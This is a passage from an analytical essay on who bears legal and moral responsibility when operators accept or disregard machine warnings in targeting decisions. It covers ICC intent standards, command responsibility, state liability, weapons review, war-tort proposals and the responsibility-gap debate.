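If the screen did not display the warning, the 70% figure cannot have affected the officer's state of mind, and prosecutors would need other evidence that he knew of the risk, such as children visible in the video. If an engineer had set the display to hide anything below 80%, the missing warning does not count against the officer. But if the officer had switched the warnings off because they slowed him down, that may show that he accepted the risk. Many national courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but Article 30 contains no such rule.

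An officer who overlooked a warning shown as one number among a dozen was careless at most, and carelessness is neither recklessness nor intent. It is hard to believe he missed the warning if he clicked a button that appears only with one, but easy to believe if he has to click that button before every strike. Bo and colleagues add that automation bias and complicated displays can keep a user from becoming aware of a risk, which makes even negligence difficult to prove.

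He might have misread "70%" as the software's confidence that the house was clear, and so thought there was a 30% chance of killing a family. That mistake helps him at the ICC, but a court that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt could still convict him for taking a 30% risk without good reason.

Suppose a commander attacked a house with fighters inside, despite a software warning that children were there too. Only four of the last 40 warnings at that level had been right, because the software kept mistaking goats for children, so he had good grounds to put the risk at 10%. Whether running that risk was reckless depends partly on how dangerous it would have been to wait. If he thought the fighters would sleep until morning, he could have watched the house for another hour. If he thought they were about to fire rockets at a town, the risk is easier to justify.

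If he believed the 70% and fired anyway, a court that accepts recklessness would probably convict him. The ICC probably would not, since 70% is well short of virtual certainty. Article 30 gives no percentage, so it is unclear how much higher the figure would have to be.

The charge would change if fighters had been in the house along with the family. The house would then have been a lawful target, and prosecutors would have to prove that the officer knew the attack would cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" compared with the military advantage. A warning that gives a probability but no number of people is poor evidence that the officer knew this.

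### What system logs can prove

Weapons that rely on software can record far more than a rifle can. Britain told a UN meeting in 2018 that the recordings an autonomous system would need might improve accountability, and the United States has made a similar argument. Both governments have an interest in arguing this because they want to keep developing such weapons, but the farmhouse case shows how a log could help.

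Suppose the log shows that the officer overrode the warning one second after it appeared. If he had dismissed his previous 300 warnings just as quickly, the click was probably a reflex, which supports his claim that he never took in the percentage. If he usually took a second but had instead spent 40 seconds on this warning, opened the video and typed "kids again, probably" to a colleague, he noticed the warning and understood it. Training records could show whether anyone had taught him what the percentage meant. Bo and colleagues suggest that using a weapon outside the conditions in its manual can also be evidence of intent or knowledge.

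Logs can also clear an accused operator or commander, for example by showing that the display had frozen or that a different officer was at the console after a shift change.

A log entry can prove that the computer displayed a warning, but not that the officer noticed it. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the entry is not enough by itself to convict. An army could get better evidence by requiring officers to type a reason before overriding a warning, though busy crews may soon enter the same reason every time.

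Investigators may be unable to explain how machine-learning software reached its output, but this matters less for establishing the officer's state of mind than for other parts of a case. The officer saw only the screen, which a log can reproduce exactly. The missing explanation is a bigger obstacle when a weapon fires by itself and investigators need to know why. Another problem is that armies hold the logs, and Bo and colleagues warn that outside investigators may not get to see them.

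### Commanders

A commander who orders an unlawful strike is responsible for his own act. In the case of the Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a person is guilty of ordering a crime if he is aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone will commit it in carrying out the order. Command responsibility, by contrast, concerns what a superior failed to do.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors have to prove that:

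- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of his failure to control them properly;
- he knew, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that they were committing it or about to;
- he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to report it for investigation.

Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I differs from Article 28 in two ways. First, it applies if superiors knew of a breach or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen. A commander with an unopened report in his inbox had such information. One who never asked for a report may not have had it, though a court could still find under Article 28 that he should have known. Second, the Protocol covers breaches, not only crimes, and provides for disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility.

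The US Army lawyer Matthew Miller writes in *Command Responsibility* (2021) that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and cannot unreasonably rely on assurances from superiors or subordinates. By that standard, commanders who never asked what the software checks have a weak defense if they say they expected it to flag the problem.

Repeated warnings can give a commander a reason to act even when a single one would not. Suppose the officer's commander reads in a weekly report that his team overrode ten warnings, each giving a 70% chance that civilians were in a house, after spending about a second on each. If the percentages are accurate and the cases independent, the chance that all ten houses were free of civilians is about 6 in a million, so the team almost certainly endangered civilians. Even if each warning had only a 14% chance of being right, the chance that at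 least one of the ten was right would be 78%. The commander therefore has strong reason to slow his team down and find out what they hit.

A court may still be unable to convict the commander, because Article 28 requires a crime by his subordinates. If they never read the warnings, they may not have known about any civilians, and then they committed no crime that the ICC recognises. On this reading, the less a team looks at its screens, the safer both it and its commander are from prosecution. A recklessness standard would close part of this loophole, because officers who knowingly approve warnings without reading them are consciously taking a risk. Under the Protocol, approving strikes without checking breaches the duty to verify, so a commander who knows about it and does nothing can face discipline whether or not anyone committed a crime.

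Prosecutors could also argue that the commander himself was virtually certain that his system would kill civilians. But Hathaway and Khan observe that international courts examine incidents one at a time. A court would have to decide which of the ten strikes he knew would kill civilians, and he may have known only that one of them was bound to.

Command responsibility applies between a commander and the people who operate a machine. Heller notes that nearly all scholars accept that it does not apply between a commander and the machine itself, because a machine is not a subordinate and its malfunction is not a crime. Prosecutors need not name the guilty operator, since the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, that they need only show that the culprits belonged to a unit under the commander's control. If a weapon malfunctions and nobody had reason to expect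 it, there is no crime for a commander to prevent. But Heller argues that an operator who keeps using the weapon after a first malfunction can hardly claim that the next one was unexpected.

### Discipline for a missed threat

If the port operator disregards a true warning and the missile kills nine soldiers, she can be punished under military law even though she attacked no one and intended no harm.

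In the United States, an operator or commander would usually be charged with dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors would have to show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed in it wilfully, through neglect or through "culpable inefficiency". US military law, as quoted by Bo and colleagues, defines simple negligence as a lack of the care that "a reasonably careful person would have exercised" in similar circumstances. In Britain, section 15 of the Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to fail to perform a duty without reasonable excuse, or to perform one negligently. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

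The two laws would often lead to the same result. If she made the radio call, matched the track to a scheduled flight and held fire, she performed her duty carefully and should be acquitted under either law. If she fell asleep, she could be convicted under either. The case is harder if she dismissed the warning within a second because the last 1,460 had been false. If her orders required a radio call every time, she failed to perform a specific duty, and habit is a weak excuse. If they left the response to her judgement, the court has to decide what a careful operator would have done after a year of false alarms, and it may find that a careful operator would have dismissed the warning just as quickly.

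The laws differ more over an operator who tried but lacked the ability. Under US military law, a failure caused by ineptitude rather than neglect is not dereliction. The British Act has no such express exception, so a badly trained operator would have to argue that she had a reasonable excuse or that her performance was not negligent.

Commanders can also reprimand or remove someone without a trial. This is quicker and needs less proof, but it means an armed service judges its own members, often in secret. After US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military took administrative action against sixteen people but brought no criminal charges.

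These rules could push operators towards firing. An operator's service can punish her for carelessness if she misses a real threat, but war-crimes law protects her if she accepts a false warning and destroys an airliner, as long as her mistake was honest. An armed force can correct this imbalance by applying the same standard of negligence to both errors. The existing offences already allow this, because firing without making a required radio call is a failure of duty, just as ignoring the screen is.

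### Whether existing law leaves a gap

Heller makes a strong case that machines do not create a new gap in accountability. A bomb can drift in the wind, and a soldier can shoot a child after mistaking a stuffed toy for a grenade. If these were honest mistakes, nobody committed a war crime, however terrible the result. A weapon that kills civilians through an error nobody foresaw therefore leaves the same gap as a soldier's honest mistake. He thinks the fair comparison is how often machines and soldiers make errors for which nobody is accountable. He also argues that involving more people can make a conviction easier, because one of them may have known about a fault that the others did not.

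Bo and colleagues agree with much of this but are less reassured. They expect autonomous weapons to expose old weaknesses in the law more often: courts disagree about recklessness and omissions, no treaty clearly defines a war crime of indiscriminate attack, and failures of precaution are not crimes. Several people could each fail in their duty without any of them having a guilty mind. They want states to specify what each person must know and do before using such a weapon.

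Heller is right that the gap predates the machines, but this does not show that it will stay the same size. Nobody has published the figures needed for his comparison. Machine warnings could widen or narrow the gap. A false threat warning gives an operator an honest belief that she might not otherwise have had, so she lacks a guilty mind. A protective warning can do the opposite by alerting her to a risk she might not otherwise have known about.

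The law professor Jens Ohlin has proposed a new crime of recklessly attacking civilians. He worries that if courts read recklessness into "intent", every lawful attack in which a commander foresees civilian deaths would count as an attack on civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that collateral damage is a separate issue. Firing at a known ammunition store while aware that a passer-by may die differs from firing at a house without caring who is inside. A separate crime would still write that difference into law. It would cover the officer who believed the 70% warning and fired without good reason, but not one who never noticed the warning. To convict the second officer, a state would have to punish negligence, which some states already do for certain war crimes, according to Bo and colleagues.

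## The responsibility of states, designers and manufacturers

Other people had settled much of the outcome before the port operator's 45 seconds to decide began, though a court-martial would concentrate on those seconds. The engineers who set the alarm threshold determined whether 20,000 passing objects would give her 20 false alarms or about 1,690. Someone also chose what the battery does if she runs out of time, and someone designed the screen on which she looks for a flight schedule. Crew size matters too, because one operator needs 75 seconds to check two tracks that turn red together, while two working side by side would need 40. If her instructors showed her only missiles, as the Patriot crews' training largely did, she has had little practice at recognising anything else.

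### From a purchase to a death

At 1.15 a.m. on 25 March 2003, during the British offensive on Basra in Iraq, Corporal Stephen Allbutt was killed and two other soldiers were seriously hurt when one British Challenger tank fired on another. The crew thought it was shooting at the enemy, according to *Soldiers' Iraq damages claims can go ahead, Supreme Court rules* in Solicitors Journal. The Court of Appeal's judgment, *Allbutt Ellis Smith v MOD*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, records that Allbutt's tank was "hull down", with the ground hiding everything below the turret.

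Deborah Allbutt and the two survivors sued the Ministry of Defence. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment, they complained that the tanks lacked devices that automatically confirm whether a vehicle is friend or foe, and that training in recognising vehicles was poor. If they were right, the sequence began when officials sent the tanks to war without the devices, and the crews did not get the better training that might have made up for this. The crew that fired then had to identify a half-hidden tank in the dark, with no machine to give a protective warning.

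The Supreme Court did not decide whether these allegations were true. The device might also have failed that night, as the Tornado's identification equipment had two days earlier. But an investigator who looks no further back than the crew that fired will not ask why they had no warning to accept or disregard.

### What a state answers for

International law can hold a state responsible without first deciding which of these people is to blame. The usual starting point is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under them, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Armed forces are part of the state, so the state is responsible for what soldiers do as soldiers, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. The Iranian operator who fired at flight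 752 without an order was therefore acting for Iran. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I also makes a state at war responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. If the state violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions, it is liable to pay compensation if the case demands it.

Neither text requires that any individual be guilty. Bo and colleagues explain that the 2001 articles contain no general requirement of fault, so a person's state of mind matters only if the particular obligation includes one. In the port case, a criminal court might convict neither the sergeant who forgot the flight schedules nor the commander who kept quiet about the mislabelled airliners. But if either lapse was a failure to take feasible precautions, the state has breached its obligation and owes full reparation. It may also have to give assurances that the breach will not happen again, which could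 mean changing the weapon or how crews use it.

A private company's engineers are not normally part of the state. Their conduct counts as the state's only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if it later adopts what they did. A state whose army buys a finished classifier may therefore not be responsible for the programmer's carelessness, but it is responsible for the army's failure to test the product.

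The bereaved usually cannot bring the claim themselves. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls compensation under the law of war "depersonalized", because the law treats the injury as one to the victim's state. That state may drop a strong claim for political reasons. The nine dockworkers killed at the port were citizens of the state that failed to stop the missile. No foreign government would claim for them, so their families would have to rely on national or human rights law.

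### Whether an honest mistake is a breach

States disagree about whether an honest mistake violates IHL. The Protocol forbids making civilians "the object of attack". On a narrow reading, this covers only deliberate attacks, so a crew that fires at a passenger plane it mistakes for a missile has not made the passengers the object of attack. In a 2021 paper that Bo and colleagues quote, the United States took a similar view of autonomous weapons, saying that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland had argued in 2017 that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those "due to malfunction or other undesired or unexpected outcomes".

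The argument for the narrow reading is that nobody can obey a rule against unforeseeable errors. The argument for the wider reading is that the state chose the weapon and only the state can fix it, while victims cannot see the logs they would need to prove carelessness. The two governments' statements do not quite contradict each other, because the Swiss statement refers to "unlawful acts" and so leaves open whether a blameless malfunction is unlawful.

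In many cases it won't matter which reading is right. An attack carried out without caring whether the target is civilian may violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and an operator may fire in good faith after someone else's careless omission. The difficult case is an error that occurs despite good testing, good training and every feasible check. Here the treaty's wording seems to favour the narrow reading, because it requires what is "feasible" and forbids harm that people could have "expected". On that reading, a state that pays for such an error does so voluntarily, unless states agree on a new rule.

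It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. Bo and colleagues report one view that a single person, such as the commander, must make the legal judgements in an attack, and another that the whole chain of command shares the task. Reports about Minab suggest that an analyst had recorded changes at the school in a system with no link to the targeting database. The commander may have made an honest mistake if only his knowledge counts, but if the chain shares the duty, the failure to link the two systems could itself be the breach.

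### Legal review of new weapons

Some of these faults are easier to find before a war. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Bo and colleagues do not count this duty as customary law, so it binds only parties to the Protocol. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

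Whether the duty covers decision-support systems is unsettled. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a report for Danish defence officials, lists this among the pressing legal concerns. According to Völkerrechtsblog, lawyers are debating whether such software is a means or method of warfare. If an army's way of choosing targets depends on a program, as Israel's reportedly did on Lavender, the program is part of the method. This is so despite the objections that software that only gives advice injures nobody, and that a rule broad enough to cover it might also cover maps and spreadsheets. The same reasoning would cover a tool that only searches for schools, because officers may take the absence of a warning as permission to attack.

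A review of the software alone would still miss how people use it. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, reviewers should consider a weapon's normal use, though not every possible misuse. If trials show that tired crews approve almost every label they see, that is the normal use, and the reviewers should judge the crew and the machine together. Lawyers who approved the port battery with two operators in approval mode have not reviewed it with one operator in veto mode, even if the software is identical.

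Software updates raise a similar problem. Bo and colleagues find some agreement that a change requires a new review if it alters the weapon's behaviour in a way that affects how IHL applies, but it is unclear how to identify such a change. Moving the threshold from middle to low should require a new review because it greatly increases the number of false alarms, even though an engineer might record it as only a settings change.

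The effects of retraining a classifier are harder to assess because nobody can see them by reading the code. Testers could replay recordings of 10,000 harmless aircraft. If the approved version gave 200 false alarms and the new one gives 300, the difference is about seven times what chance would normally produce, and the lawyers should review the weapon again. This test is quick enough to run after every update, which matters when the enemy changes its drones every few weeks. Testers would also need recordings or imitations of real threats to check whether the new version misses more missiles. Weapons that keep learning in the field may need continuous review.

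Article 36 sets no level of reliability that a weapon must reach to pass review. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate, and suggest that nobody can answer this in the abstract. States do not have to publish their reviews. A state that skips a review is also unlikely to be held responsible, because the omission seldom injures another state.

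### Why victims rarely win in court

Relatives of some of those killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government for negligence and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system for defective design. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of both claims.

The judges did not think the subject was beyond them. They held that courts can review military decisions, especially when the plaintiffs want only money, and cited a 1900 case in which the Supreme Court had ordered the Navy to return two captured fishing boats. But nobody can sue the US government for damages unless Congress has consented, and its general consent excludes claims arising from combat "during time of war". The judges decided that the fighting in the Gulf was a time of war although Congress had never declared one. They gave three reasons for the exclusion:

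- The prospect of paying damages makes people careful, and Congress did not want forces in combat to hesitate when they needed to be bold.
- War harms countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only the few whom negligence had harmed.
- Damages also punish, and few Americans would want to punish their servicemen for acts they took to save their own lives.

The crew's carelessness was therefore irrelevant. The court said the government would be immune even if the crew had shot down the civilian aircraft deliberately.

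The companies could not claim the government's immunity, but the judges held that federal law barred the lawsuit against them too. They reasoned that neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to people the forces target with authorised fire. They said Aegis existed partly to protect American sailors, and "surely" not to protect the enemy or people associated with it. The judges also said the airliner had left a joint civil and military airport, flown near a combat zone and "failed to communicate its civilian status". The last point is doubtful, because the airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code throughout.

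The first and third reasons fit a ship's crew much better than a manufacturer. A designer deciding whether to put altitude on a large screen has months to think and is not under fire, and more caution by the designer would not make any sailor hesitate. Only the second reason applies equally to crews and manufacturers. The ruling also concerns American damages law and does not release the United States from its duty under IHL to take constant care to spare civilians. Other US courts have since disputed how far the protection of contractors extends, so a similar claim might be decided differently today.

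The families got money through diplomacy instead. According to its published pleadings at the International Court of Justice, the United States had immediately announced that it would compensate them. Iran still brought a case before the court, alleging breaches of several treaties and of the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. The two governments settled in 1996, before any judgment. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million and admitted no fault. Nobody ever ruled on whether the crew, the Navy or the designers had failed in a legal duty.

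British soldiers have had more success, at least in getting a hearing. Under the doctrine of combat immunity, the government is not liable for the negligence of people in active operations against the enemy. In 2003, a High Court judge extended this to planning and preparation, according to the Law Gazette. In *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), a majority of the UK Supreme Court rejected that extension and let the Challenger claims go to trial because decisions about equipment and training were far enough removed from the pressures of battle. Three of the seven judges would have dismissed them, essentially because they thought a court was the wrong place to resolve such matters.

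Lord Hope, one of the majority, later told Parliament that combat immunity "remains part of our law" (Hope, 2013, in *Lord Hope of Craighead*, a record of his speeches). Policy Exchange's *The Fog of Law* (2017) opens with his warning that forces should not have to fight "under the threat of litigation if things should go wrong". The British distinction between preparing and fighting addresses that concern but still exposes the person who chose the equipment to litigation. In the port case, it would protect the operator's decision to fire but not necessarily the choice of threshold. It helps soldiers more than foreign civilians, though, because the ministry owes duties to the people it employs. American soldiers cannot use it because a 1950 Supreme Court decision, *Feres v. United States*, bars them from suing their government over service-related injuries.

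### Liability without proof of fault

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) proposes a way around these obstacles. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and a "war tort" would be a serious violation of IHL for which a state must pay. Liability for autonomous weapons would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. A state could reduce or avoid payment only by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

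Crootof compares the use of autonomous weapons to other lawful activities that are dangerous no matter how carefully people do them. When such a weapon kills the wrong people, it may be almost impossible to trace the error to a particular programmer or commander. A negligence rule would also let a state avoid paying by taking reasonable care, even if it had no good reason to use the weapon there. Under strict liability, the state would have to pay regardless of how careful it was, which gives it a reason to use the weapon less often as well as more carefully.

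Crootof suggests a treaty and a special tribunal, with independent officials who could sue on behalf of victims. The International Court of Justice would be of limited use, because in 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its general jurisdiction, and China, France, Russia and the United States had not. Crootof admits that states have resisted similar rules on cross-border pollution for decades, but points out that they often pay victims voluntarily. Between 2001 and early 2007, the United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq or their families. A civil rule might let governments accept responsibility without seeming to confess to a crime.

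One objection is that strict liability would upset a compromise on which the law of war rests. Ronen argues in *Avoid or compensate*, which predates Crootof's article, that such a rule would probably disrupt the existing balance of powers and interests. That balance leaves civilians to bear the losses from lawful attacks. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) argues that the policy reasons for states' near-total immunity do not justify it. The *Koohi* judges' fear that liability would make soldiers timid is also weaker here, because the treasury would pay rather than the operator.

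Crootof's definition creates a more serious difficulty. If a war tort must violate IHL and a blameless malfunction does not, strict liability would not cover the malfunctions for which it is most needed. In a second article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) avoids this by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts too. That wider rule would cost states far more, so they would be less likely to accept it.

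The 2016 proposal also depends on distinguishing autonomous weapons from all others. Crootof uses Iran Air 655 as an example and writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner, but the official inquiry found that the crew had misread correct data. People also decided to fire, so her strict liability rule probably would not apply. Even with the same software and the same airliner, the port battery would be under strict liability in veto mode but perhaps not in approval mode. A government could then save money by having an operator press a button after every warning, whether or not there was time to check it, and blaming the operator when the warning was false. A rule that covered any wrongful attack based on a machine's classification would remove that incentive.

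Neither version would compensate the dockworkers, because their own state did not attack them. A state that pays for shooting at airliners but not for failing to detect missiles has a financial reason to raise the alarm threshold, even though more attacks would then arrive without warning. This incentive is less perverse than it seems, because a state already suffers when a missile hits its own port, whereas the harm from shooting down an airliner usually falls on foreigners. But the dockworkers' families would still need a claim, and a national law could provide one by letting them sue over a badly chosen threshold or a missing siren.

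## Moral blame for disregarding or obeying a machine

A court could award money to the dockworkers' families without deciding whether the operator deserves blame for their deaths. Philosophers usually make blame depend on control and knowledge. Matthias wrote in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a person is responsible only if he knows the particular facts surrounding his action and can freely choose between suitable alternatives. Holding someone responsible can mean expecting her to explain her intentions and beliefs, which philosophers call answerability, or it can mean blaming her, with resentment or censure. An operator may therefore owe the families an explanation even if she doesn't deserve blame.

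A machine's warning can change how much blame an operator deserves by changing what she knows. After a true threat warning, she can't claim she didn't know about the danger. A false warning gives her a reason to believe something untrue, which partly excuses her for firing. Some warnings make no difference because they repeat what anyone could see. An article on War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, describes an imaginary drone that sends Lieutenant William Calley a message urging him to protect non-combatants. In 1968, Calley's men killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. He could see who they were, so he would have been just as guilty without the message.

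A warning adds to an operator's control only if she has the time and means to act on it, and she runs out of time when the system flags two tracks as threats at once. She also has less control than she seems to if the machine's threat label is her only evidence, because she can choose whether to act but has no grounds of her own for the choice.

### Blame for the decision and blame for earlier failures

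Suppose the operator fires on a quiet day without making a radio call, because she thinks the software is nearly always right. Firing at once might be sensible if that were true, but she had skipped the briefing where intelligence staff explained that four in five warnings on quiet days are false. Her main fault was skipping the briefing, and she could have foreseen that this might lead her to misjudge a warning. If her commander had never held a briefing, the fault would be mostly his.

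The same distinction applies to an operator who disregards a true warning out of habit. The United States told a UN expert group that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment" (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). An operator who reflexively dismisses warnings exercises no more judgment than that, and it makes little sense to criticise her split-second reasoning when she did not reason at all. It is fairer to criticise whoever let checking become a reflex, which may be the operator, or a commander who gave her 1,460 false alarms in a year and no practice with real ones.

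### The responsibility gap

Matthias begins his argument with ordinary machines. The user learns from the operating manual what a machine will do, and so control passes from the manufacturer to the user. The user is responsible if a candle burns normally and sets the house on fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings in response to experience. Nobody is responsible for what a machine does if nobody had enough control over it. Matthias accepts that blameless accidents have always happened, but he expects them to become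 more common as people come to depend on learning machines, and he doubts that society will give the machines up.

The argument is weaker for a classifier that an army stops training before use, because testers can measure how often it errs even if they cannot predict each error. In another of his examples, a program looks for lung cancer in places that have no senior pathologist, and its designers made misses very rare by accepting more false alarms. He says nobody can justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if the program's limits were clear beforehand. That may be right, but the designers still chose the trade-off and the clinic accepted it, so both can be held responsible for it, as can whoever set the threshold at the port.

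Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, developed a similar idea into an argument against autonomous weapons:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can bear responsibility for the people it kills. Without that, an army treats its enemies like vermin.
2. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender.
3. Its programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. The more autonomous the machine is, the less they can predict or control it, much as parents cannot control their grown children.
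4. A commander is responsible when artillery shells land off target, because he accepted that risk. But if the machine really chose its own target, blaming him for the choice is unfair.
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, and a machine cannot suffer.
6. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow accepts that some deaths in any war are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths. He thinks requiring human approval avoids the problem for now, but he expects combat to become too fast for such approval. He also sees a version of the problem when a person makes the final decision, such as a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark objects as friend or foe. He asks whether anyone can still hold the pilot responsible if a mark is wrong, and the port operator is in the same position.

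*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects the argument and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. One difficulty with the argument is that the machine must choose freely enough to take the decision away from the commander, but not freely enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow anticipates this and compares the machine to a child soldier, who makes real choices but is too young to be blamed for them. The comparison partly undermines his argument. If child soldiers killed civilians, most people would blame the commander who sent them into battle, because he gave weapons to people he could not control. In *Robots and respect*, published nine years after the original article, Sparrow (2016) himself made an ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting in some circumstances.

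### Who could answer instead

Critics of the gap argument have suggested that responsibility may rest with those who deploy the weapon, that several people may share it, or that someone may take it on as part of a role. One test of these replies is a case in which the software labels a track hostile, but the operator, on good but misleading evidence, takes it for a late airliner and holds fire. The track is a missile, and it kills nine dockworkers. The software was right, so the case doesn't depend on an unpredictable machine. If the attack was unlawful, the enemy who launched the missile is to blame, so the responsibility gap isn't complete. But the families may still want someone on their own side to answer for the failure to stop the missile.

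The commander who deployed the battery let his crew overrule the software, knowing that some of their refusals would be mistaken. If the policy prevented more deaths than it caused, he can justify it to the families and deserves no blame. If he never checked whether the crew's refusals improved on the software's labels, he deserves some blame for that, even though this refusal was reasonable.

Sharing responsibility makes sense if several people made small mistakes. For example, an airline clerk may have posted the wrong departure time, and the sergeant may have failed to load the correction. But if everyone took proper care, there is no blame to share. A complex system can also make it hard to identify who was at fault. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that responsibility is harder to assign as systems become more complex.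 Better records would help to identify the person at fault, but only if there is one.

Taking on responsibility by role is the most unusual of the three proposals. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever autonomous machines do. A general who had done this for the port could explain the deaths to the families, apologise on behalf of the army and resign. This would meet part of Sparrow's demand, because he thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. But although an army can decide in advance who will answer for a death, agreeing to answer for it does not make the general deserve blame, just as a volunteer who served a thief's prison sentence would not become a thief.

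### The moral crumple zone

Someone may be blamed even when nobody deserves much blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame to the nearest human, who may have had little control.

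In one of her main cases, people overrode a machine that was working correctly. In 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut itself down after workers accidentally blocked its water supply. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators thought there was too much water and turned them off, and more than a third of the core melted.

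The operators controlled the pumps, but the control room gave them poor information. They had to infer the amount of water from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. No indicator showed that valves needed for the emergency supply were closed. The managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident. Even so, newspapers mostly blamed human error, and a presidential commission that found wider problems still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that attention to them obscured the role of the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

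Well-known accidents can show that the wrong people are sometimes blamed, but not how often. The military record is mixed. The Pentagon disciplined nobody over Iran Air 655, and the Defense Science Board attributed much of the fault for the Patriot shootdowns to people other than the operators. Armed forces may protect their crews as well as their equipment. The idea that the wrong people are blamed can also excuse too much. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The driver had little control over the software, but she could control where she looked, and US accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

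On the opposing view, a soldier who accepts a post also accepts responsibility for what she does in it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that responsibility should stay, undiluted, with the humans who decide when and how to use force. Holding the operator responsible gives her a reason to check before she acts and gives victims a person to question. She can also tell her commander before the shift that one person cannot check two tracks in 45 seconds.

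But an operator who accepts a post commits only to the job she could reasonably have understood it to be. A conscript may have had no choice, and a volunteer who heard that the software was "95% accurate" may have agreed to a much easier job than the one she got. She should answer for her own decision, including a careless one, but accepting the post does not make her responsible for the engineer's choice of threshold or for the failure to brief her.

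### Disregarding a machine that is usually right

Suppose the software identifies 95% of objects correctly, while the operator, working alone, identifies 80%. Half of the objects are threats, and the two make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases, they disagree 230 times, and the software is right in 190 of those. An operator who always trusted herself over the software would make 190 mistakes in those cases, while the software would make 40. If she knew these figures and had nothing else to go on, overruling the software would needlessly endanger people, and she would deserve blame for it.

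Filler applies similar reasoning to commanders. Philosophers speak of "dirty hands" when someone does wrong to prevent something worse. In his view, a commander who relies on slower or less discriminating human judgement may also have dirty hands if a more precise AI system could have spared civilians or protected friendly forces. However, he describes the AI in his example as less proven. A commander can reasonably distrust precision that nobody has demonstrated under the conditions he faces, although he can also ask for the system to be tested.

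An operator's strongest reason to disregard a generally better machine is evidence that the machine doesn't have, such as an airline's markings seen through a camera that the software doesn't use. She can then be right to hold fire, even though the software is still right more often than she is. In the invented case, for example, the operator's own observation cut the probability of a threat from 72% to 8%.

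A vague feeling that the track looks wrong is not enough by itself to outweigh the label. Her record of 80% makes her ordinary judgement worth odds of only 4 to 1, against the label's 19 to 1, so it is fair to ask what she knew that the machine did not. An experienced operator may notice things she cannot put into words, and her past disagreements with the software can show whether she does. If she was usually right when she felt this sure, her hunch deserves weight. If nobody kept a record, her confidence is poor evidence, because people often overestimate their own ability, as Douer and Meyer's students did.

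Even an unwise refusal may not be culpable if her superiors never told her how much better the software was.

### Killing, failing to protect and accepting risk

Measures of accuracy weight all mistakes equally, but many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to prevent a death. Suppose either mistake would lead to the same number of deaths, and killing is *k* times as bad as failing to prevent a death. The operator should then fire only if the probability of a threat is above *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 50% when *k* is 1, 75% when it is 3, and 91% when it is 10. At the port, 92% of warnings are right during a raid and 19% on a quiet day. At all three values of *k*, she may therefore fire during the raid and should hold fire on the quiet day. The choice among these values changes the decision only when the probability of a threat is between 50% and 91%.

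The operator's job is to protect the port, which complicates this comparison. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer deserves much more blame than a passer-by who does the same, and the operator is likewise more to blame if she carelessly disregards a true warning. But her duty to the dockworkers gives her no right to kill passengers who threaten nobody, so she still needs strong evidence before she fires. Disregarding a protective warning means attacking, so in that case the weight given to killing favours following the machine's advice.

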